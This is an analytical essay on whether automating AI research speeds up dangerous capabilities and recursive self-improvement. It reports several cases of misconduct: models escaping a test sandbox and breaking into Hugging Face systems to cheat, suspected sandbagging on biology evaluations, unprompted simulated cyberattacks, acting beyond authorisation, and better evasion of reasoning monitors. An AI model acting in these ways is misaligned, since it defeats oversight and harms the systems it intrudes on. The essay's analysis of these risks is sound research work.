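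The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the April 2026 results for the first simulation. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. In May, the institute tested a later saved version of the same model, which finished in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the second simulation as an industrial control system that no model had got through before.

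With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The counts on the first network alone therefore don't establish that the May version was better, although its success on the second network makes this more likely.

A long attack also magnifies small improvements. Suppose that every step has the same probability of success, p, and that one failure ends the attempt. Then

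chance of finishing = p^32

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the whole task only about 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry. But they help explain how a modest general gain in reliability could produce an ability that the previous model appeared to lack.

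The institute's network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but doesn't claim to know how the model would do against well-defended ones.

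According to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal security test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw, and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that these skills also work outside simulations.

Later evidence is more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did better than GPT-6 Astra on some tests of AI research. Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-6.2 system card, interprets the cyberattack results as a moderate improvement, but notes that one outside tester, Irregular, found none. So a gain in research skill need not bring an equal gain in attack skill, even though cyberattack is the dangerous field closest to coding.

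### The evaluation problem

Targeted repair works only as well as its grader, and some skills are much harder to grade than others. Grading is fairly easy in cybersecurity, at least for some kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues explain that a standard tool distinguishes real memory errors from false reports, and that all 112 Firefox bugs they reported from Opus 4.6 were genuine. With a grader that reliable, the repair loop can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing power.

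In a biology laboratory, researchers have to wait for cells to grow before they know whether an experiment worked. Suppose a project takes two weeks of reading, planning and analysis and eight weeks of lab work. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the lab work, the project takes 8.2 weeks instead of ten, which is about 22% faster.

Slow feedback also leaves a model with fewer graded attempts to train on. A program that grades an attempt in a minute can grade 1,440 a day on one machine, while a two-week bench experiment gives 26 results a year. A laboratory can run experiments in parallel, but each one uses materials and usually someone's time. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning that experienced people can't fully write it down, so a model has little text to learn it from.

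Genewein and colleagues think AI developers may overcome a shortage of good training data by having models learn from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. This method suits cyberattack very well, because a simulated network can run exactly the same software as a real one, and a flaw found in that software will also exist in the real network. Simulations of living cells are far less accurate.

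The problem also arises outside laboratories. A program can confirm that a training run got faster, but nobody can quickly judge whether a propaganda campaign changed a country's politics or whether a plan for evading human control would have worked. A developer can substitute a quicker measure, such as a judge model's opinion, but this brings back the problem of poor graders.

### Biology at the desk and at the bench

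Some parts of biology have quick, digital feedback, and general models are improving at them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models matched or beat specialised biology models on most of the computational protein tasks tested, using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets. OpenAI suggests that the models draw on their knowledge of mathematics and physics as well as biology. If so, this would be the kind of carry-over that the amplifier claim depends on.

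Those are the developer's own results, and specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates to test. Predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness. The work had a peaceful purpose, and designing a protein that attaches to a target is far from producing a weapon.

CSIS describes two studies that separate writing about laboratory work from doing it. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. These are odds rather than probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

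The other study, a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), had 153 novices attempt multistage laboratory work. CSIS reports that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it. This is the best evidence against a quick carry-over to biological weapons, because the trial measured people's performance rather than a model's knowledge.

A trial of this size can produce a null result even when there is a real effect. If the participants formed two equal groups of about 76, and 5% of people could complete the work without AI, about four people in the group without AI would finish. If AI doubled that rate, about eight would finish in the other group, but chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often. The trial is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

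The models also dated from mid-2025, and later ones know more biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that on three of four knowledge benchmarks, this newer OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had tested before. A new trial would have to test whether that extra knowledge helps a novice in the lab. A trained scientist with a good laboratory is a different case, since they already have the hands-on skill and may lack only information that a model can supply.

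### GPT-6.2's uneven biology results

Gains in AI research may not always carry over to biology, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the model's safety tests, including separate groups of biology tests for two levels of danger, High and Critical. Mowshowitz reads the scores as having slipped slightly on the High-level tests and risen a little overall on the Critical-level ones. By contrast, he calls the improvement on one research test, which involves training a small language model faster, "a huge jump".

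Independent tests support the view that the model's biology capabilities changed little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear step up. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. On a test of evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

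Other testers reached different conclusions. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats out of the model and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). But according to Mowshowitz, Sequitur Research found large improvements when it had the model run a simulated laboratory project of several weeks without help.

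He suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model held back on purpose because it recognised a test of dangerous abilities. This would fit the gap between the results, since Sequitur's simulation used harmless organisms and might have looked less like such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did.

SecureBio's results fit this explanation poorly. A model that held back on dangerous topics should have done worse in virology and human pathogens, which sound the most alarming. The actual scores rose in those areas and fell in molecular biology and specialised knowledge. The changes were small, so this is only mild evidence.

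A more mundane explanation is that the tests measure different things. Sequitur's project required planning, using instruments and recovering from mistakes over a long period, all skills that an AI research agent also needs. SecureBio's knowledge tests depend more on facts learned in training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work done at a computer terminal, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, research ability carries over to biological work on a computer sooner than to biological knowledge, and flat scores on question-and-answer tests could be falsely reassuring.

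All of these results concern one model's own abilities. They are good evidence that skill at AI research doesn't automatically bring skill at biology, but they don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra's research might affect its successors.

### Persuasion

Progress in persuasion isn't slowed by physical work with molecules or machinery, but success is harder to define. Donations are one of the better measures because people give real money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, and that it also out-persuaded debate champions.

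This means AI can already persuade people. It is less informative about whether gains in AI research carry over to persuasion, because comparing AI with people measures how persuasive AI is but doesn't identify which kind of progress made it so. The cause could be general improvements in reasoning and knowledge, training in conversation, or simply a model's ability to answer every objection with a relevant fact, however many are raised.

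A developer who wanted a more persuasive model could get feedback within minutes by asking people what they think before and after a conversation with it. But CSIS argues that mass political influence also takes an audience and access to platforms, which AI doesn't supply when it generates propaganda. A more persuasive model is most useful to those who already have an audience, such as a government or a company with millions of users.

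### Acting without permission

An agent that can do AI research unattended for days has to plan, use tools, notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach. It would need the same skills to act outside human control, so gains in AI research almost automatically increase its ability to do that. Whether the model will use that ability without permission is a separate question, and better research methods could make this less likely or more likely.

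Recent evidence about how models behave is worrying. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in AI Security Institute tests, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. According to the same article, OpenAI said it withheld the next version because the model didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorisation. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

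Three related models from one company are too few to show that capable models inevitably behave this way. Developers can also quickly tell whether an agent broke a rule in a simulation, so they can train against rule-breaking. They get much less feedback on how the agent would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

### Which fields come first

The fields differ both in how fast feedback arrives and in how good the evidence for carry-over is.

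| Field | Speed of feedback | Evidence that general gains carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Seconds to hours, often automatic | Strong: large jumps in company and government tests, and a real intrusion |
| Autonomous action | Hours to days in simulation; poor for behaviour when unobserved | Fairly strong for ability, mixed for conduct |
| Persuasion | Minutes for one conversation; months or years for political effects | Strong that AI persuades well, weak on what made it so |
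| Biology and chemistry | Fast for computer design; days to months for laboratory work | Moderate for design and planning, weak for physical work |

Chemistry, like biology, depends on materials and practical skill, and there is less evidence about it. CSIS cites 2025 findings from the AI Security Institute that frontier models had exceeded expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests, but those tests also measure answers, not laboratory work.

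Biology's place at the bottom depends on experiments staying slow and necessary. A model that could predict their results would let a researcher skip many of the experiments that would fail. OpenAI has begun to test for this with Bio-Probe, which Turner describes. The test gives the model a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and the model estimates how likely the result is to support the hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. The sample is small, but a large and repeated improvement on such a test would be a better early warning for biology than a few more points on a knowledge benchmark.

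## Can the process feed itself, or does it run into limits?

The second premise of the amplifier claim is that AI progress speeds up when AI systems do the research. This could happen in at least three ways, with very different consequences.

Suppose a lab's software doubles in quality every six months. Over five years that makes ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. Automation might add a single burst of progress worth two more doublings and then let the pace return to normal, for a five-year total of about 4,000-fold. Or it might permanently double the pace, which gives twenty doublings, or about a millionfold. Or it might start a self-sustaining acceleration. While that lasted, each doubling would make the next one come sooner, even if the lab added no people, computing power or money.

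A steady, faster pace of AI research could be dangerous even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast as people could manage alone, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### A model with two opposing forces

Better AI adds to the research workforce, while each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Ord and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both analyse this contest with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form,

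growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up as effort increases. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed of progress, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

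For progress to stay at a steady pace, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Software (A) then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort (R), and this ratio is called the returns to research, r.

Suppose AI does all the research, and better software lets the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes k · A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

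With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the formula gives these results:

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.93 times | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.07 times | 11.2 months | 84 months |

An r above 1 doesn't necessarily mean an abrupt jump. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes only about 12 days less than the first, a difference too small to detect with today's measurements. Even the tenth doubling comes only 15 months sooner than it would at a constant pace.

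The size of the workforce on the first day of full automation could matter more than r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that labs could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If research effort jumped a hundredfold, the r = 0.8 lab would start out 6.3 times as fast (100^0.4). Each doubling would still take longer than the last, but the lab would complete all ten, a roughly thousandfold improvement, in about 13 months instead of 84.

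That calculation treats a hundred times as many researchers as a hundred times as much research, which is a big assumption when they all have to share the same computers.

### Why the curve would not go vertical

At r = 1.2, the formula implies that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into seven and a half years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, meaning that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

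Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity. Genewein and colleagues also expect that frictions would normally bend the curve into an S-shape long before that point, but say that nobody knows when those frictions would take hold in automated AI research.

Ord says one of these frictions is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to the improved system that does the next round of research. He illustrates its importance with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computer chips in two years. They then run on the new chips and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings.

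Ord proves that a loop of separate rounds reaches a singularity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The gains must also add up without limit, but they don't have to grow from round to round. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even enormous improvements per round can't produce a singularity.

Suppose that each doubling in the r = 1.2 case required a new three-month training run. Doubling times would shrink to three months by the eleventh doubling, and software would then improve sixteenfold a year, compared with fourfold at the start. Ord considers this kind of path plausible, with progress accelerating while AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter, then continuing at a faster, steady pace set by machines, and finally leveling off as it approaches some ceiling.

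Ord also cautions that real acceleration in a capability measure, such as growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, would not show that the curve was heading for a singularity. Measurements over a limited period can't settle that without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He adds that models like the one above describe software that needs less compute to run, so they describe a growing workforce of equally clever AI researchers. He treats this as something like a lower bound, because a lab could also make the researchers cleverer.

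(Readers who compare papers should know that Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The first row of the table would be 1.1 in his notation. Both versions have their threshold at 1.)

### Estimates of r

Forethought concludes that r probably exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. That is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements in post-training. A second estimate, that the cost of running a model halves about every 3.6 months, is probably too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months, which means efficiency improves fourfold a year. They argue that research effort, which they approximate by the number of human researchers, has probably grown more slowly. If effort triples each year, for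 example, fourfold progress implies an r of about 1.26.

Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power for experiments as research effort. They put growth in staff, experimental computing power and software efficiency at about threefold a year each, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the threshold. These inputs are so rough that r could easily be above or below 1.

Their paper lists other estimates of software progress, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of sixfold a year. The table below converts each estimate to a value of r by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of three, which assumes that research effort triples every year.

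| Software progress per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | Performance across many benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The two most relevant estimates of r, which cover all stages of development, differ by a factor of almost two. In the simple model, that is roughly the difference between an acceleration nobody would notice for years and one that would be obvious fairly soon.

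Researchers agree more about what happens when AI doesn't do the research itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical studies by Eth and Davidson and by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho find that better software doesn't sustain an acceleration while the research workforce stays the same size. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI adding to the workforce.

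### Does better AI add enough research?

The simple model takes for granted that research effort rises in step with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with something that labs could measure. They multiply three quantities, and progress in AI capabilities feeds itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. the returns to research, r;
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
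3. the number of index points gained each time software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. For the process to feed itself, the second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort. Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, so those 4.5 points have to double the lab's research effort.

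The paper makes a rough comparison using the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

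The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he illustrates this with a chart based on the same economic model. But the threshold of 15% is less than twice 9%, so it is unclear where a factor of 5 to 10 comes from.

One likely source is the difference between a researcher's productivity and a lab's total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that labor is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds in proportion to that share, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only 59% (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59). That is less than 3% per index point, about a fifth of what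 the loop needs. If staff are only twice as productive, the gain is less than a tenth of what the loop needs. These assumptions give almost exactly Naam's range.

Other reasonable assumptions give the opposite answer. An average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. If AI did nothing for productivity over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. If software instead improves tenfold a year, r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and even the 9% average is enough. Both cases take the fourfold figure at face value, so they are less likely than the pessimistic ones, but they aren't absurd.

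On balance, the evidence is against a self-sustaining acceleration today. It is much weaker evidence about next year, because the loop's strength depends on how much each new model adds. Naam himself says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The most useful missing figure is the share of each lab's research budget that goes to running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't publish the share itself. Two of the economists behind the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they study these loops to forecast capabilities, because METR's risk assessments depend partly on how capable future systems will be.

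### More researchers, same computers

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. According to one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If a lab multiplies its researchers by a hundred but keeps the same processors, each researcher gets a hundredth as much computing power.

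How much limited computing power would slow automated research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose researchers account for one third of research effort and computing power for two thirds. If the lab can substitute one for the other fairly easily, a hundredfold increase in researchers alone raises total effort about 4.6-fold (100^(1/3)). But suppose each discovery needs a fixed amount of thought followed by a fixed amount of computation, and the computation takes two thirds of the time. Then even infinitely many researchers could make discoveries only 1.5 times as fast.

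Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which case is closer to reality by studying how labs responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. The ideal test would randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each research team gets, but it would be expensive. A much cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

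Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much next year, the same processors can run twice as many. This is a good reply if researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of about today's size. It is less convincing if larger frontier models require larger experiments, because the computing power saved then goes into making each experiment bigger.

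The computing power for the final training run poses a similar problem. Research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 100 units of training compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the lab gets more processors.

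But labs may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. A lab with a fixed supply would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a real possibility. There is little evidence either way, since no frontier lab has worked for long with a fixed supply.

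Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips multiply effective computing power by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by about 2.5 and better algorithms by about 3, for a combined increase of about elevenfold. If chips got no cheaper and spending stayed flat, software alone would have to progress about 2.2 times as fast as it does now to keep up that pace.

Hardware is unlikely to stop improving. Forethought holds it constant to isolate the effect of software, and says that an intelligence explosion is more likely if hardware keeps improving. Better models also earn more money, which pays for more processors to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any AI researchers, although it would be slower than the software loop. The economic loop depends on power supplies, investors and eventually the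 size of the whole economy.

### Harder ideas

An older objection is that returns may diminish. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that designing intelligent machines may be like playing chess, where extra computing power helps less and less. If the rate of improvement were proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. That would refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

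Chess is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve, though, because how fast progress looks depends on the scale. Computer chess has improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale used to rate players. But Ord explains that Elo is logarithmic, so steady gains in rating mean that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The same record can therefore be accurately described as slow progress or explosive progress. The blog post's point about the burden of proof is stronger, because people who predict an explosion do need to explain why the returns in machine design would be high enough.

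A 2026 experiment by METR provides more direct evidence of diminishing returns. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. When people do this work, each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but within a run their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

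This is good evidence that a lab can't get unlimited progress by running more copies of today's agents. It is weaker evidence about what better agents could do, because a more capable model might find improvements that today's agents can't. The agents' curve also comes from a single run.

Some software has little room to improve. Forethought describes a study of how efficiently many families of algorithms, inside and outside AI, handle large problems. Nearly half barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI software has been in the fast group so far, but parts of it have obvious limits. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

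AI is also likely to improve some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose a training run consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the run still costs half as much as before, so efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also help with the remaining step. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in work such as designing new architectures.

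The gains could be uneven outside AI research as well. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, the narrow skills that improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate than the broad skills that most of the economy needs. They expect the acceleration to favour software and mathematics. It would probably help cyberattacks too, so even narrow gains could be dangerous.

### Training time and data

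A new algorithm helps with the next round of research only after a lab has used it. If that requires a new training run of several months, the run limits how quickly the cycle can repeat. Forethought replies, correctly, that greater efficiency can shorten the runs. But when software efficiency doubles, a lab can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, not both. A lab that keeps shortening its runs therefore gives up part of the improvement in each generation.

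Other ways of improving an AI system are much faster, such as training an existing model further or changing the code around an agent, and a code change can take seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest methods would get very far alone, since each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. At the other extreme, inventing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. The generation time of the whole process therefore depends a lot on which improvements still matter once the quick ones run out.

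Data could also be a limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs can probably benefit only once from cleaning up the text used in pretraining. Practice tasks for post-training look more promising because AI systems can help write them. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to hold back particular skills, such as laboratory work, than to stop progress altogether.

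### Loops that fade, and loops between labs

Diminishing returns and self-sustaining acceleration can both be real at different times. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses the loop much as an epidemiologist analyses an infection. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. In AI research, the equivalent reproduction number is

(potential gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) / rate at which research gets harder

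A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the value is above 1, and its effect fades if the value is below 1. The middle quantity covers every step between a good idea and a working successor, including review, testing and deployment. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the potential gain there is presumably lost at this stage.

The formula doesn't include total speed, so a lab with a huge budget can make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1, and a lab just above 1 may look ordinary. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the effect can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however many researchers the lab has.

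Burtsev simulates several cases in which the current approach to AI has a fixed ceiling. He places AGI (roughly human-level general AI) halfway to that ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way. The peak reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formula.

| Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
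| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and invented the strength of the feedback, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison is still useful because it shows no sudden change when the reproduction number reaches 1. In the middle row, the number is barely above 1 and falls below it again before AGI, but superintelligence arrives about 70 years sooner than without feedback. Weak feedback that never pushes the number above 1 still brings superintelligence forward by more than 20 years. In every case, the research eventually gets so hard that the acceleration ends, unless someone discovers a new approach with a higher ceiling.

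Measuring one lab may also miss an acceleration across the industry. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same lab and 0.4 units at its rival, which copies some of the ideas. Each lab could correctly report that its internal loop was fading, because its own reproduction number is 0.7, but the two labs together have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of labs that shared a lot went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a group that kept most discoveries private, even though he gave the sharing labs less research effort.

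## Why are frontier labs trying to automate AI research?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say their models already help build the next ones, and all expect the models' share of the work to grow. They also say this could end with people losing control of AI.

### What the labs say they are building

OpenAI has the most definite plan. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline.

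OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes, even on tasks of only four to eight hours.

The system OpenAI plans for 2028 would still work under human supervision. The company wants it to advance both alignment and deep learning, the neural-network methods behind current models. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get" to full recursive self-improvement.

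Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets no deadline for automation and describes it as a trend with three possible outcomes. It could stall, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. AI could do most of the development while people set the direction, or it could take over the whole process. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the piece, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Anthropic influences this trend itself, because its managers decide how much research to hand to Claude.

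Google's leaders have described the company as being at an early stage of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In October 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin said it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports. Later that month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI".

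Brin's enthusiasm is harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's own safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model he was promoting. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the report found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and rated the risk from such an acceleration as low for now. Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released other models since the report, so the situation may have changed. But the report relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and Kavukcuoglu was giving a newspaper interview, so neither is strong evidence.

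Some investors are also funding new companies devoted entirely to self-improving AI. One, Recursive, raised $650 million in 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It plans to build AI that improves AI, then apply the same approach to other sciences, but it had published no concrete technical results at the time. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, the venture capital firm that co-led the investment, sums up the idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code." This leaves out most of the difficulty, since better code alone doesn't give a model better weights.

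### The reasons they give

Competition is the simplest reason. A lab whose AI can do research may be able to build its next model before its rivals build theirs. Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero" for Google. Pichai said in an interview with Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue to leave computing power for frontier AI development. That business had grown 82% in the latest quarter, so Google could presumably have sold the capacity. This decision is stronger evidence of Google's priorities than its executives' statements about them, though it covers all frontier research, not only automation.

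AI researchers are also expensive to employ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One, who had worked at a frontier lab, suggested that $100,000 of computing power might buy research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab would earn more by using its best model for its own research than by renting it to customers. In 12 of the interviews, researchers expected labs to keep such models to themselves so that competitors could not use them. A startup founder disagreed, saying that labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and need revenue to show investors.

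The labs also promise faster science. Anthropic expects the skills of a system that can do AI research to transfer to other sciences, and OpenAI says automated research can make advanced intelligence cheaper for people worldwide. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Slow experiments would limit AI's help with medicine just as they limit its help with biological weapons, so a lab can't consistently promise rapid cures while treating the biological danger as remote.

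One reason is safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and that capable, aligned systems could secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

Anthropic has some evidence for the alignment half of this. In April 2026 it gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can search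 for alignment methods, but much weaker evidence that the methods they find will work where they are needed.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, used for defence, found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. People struggled to fix them fast enough, so finding flaws faster would not have helped much by itself.

### Building what they warn about

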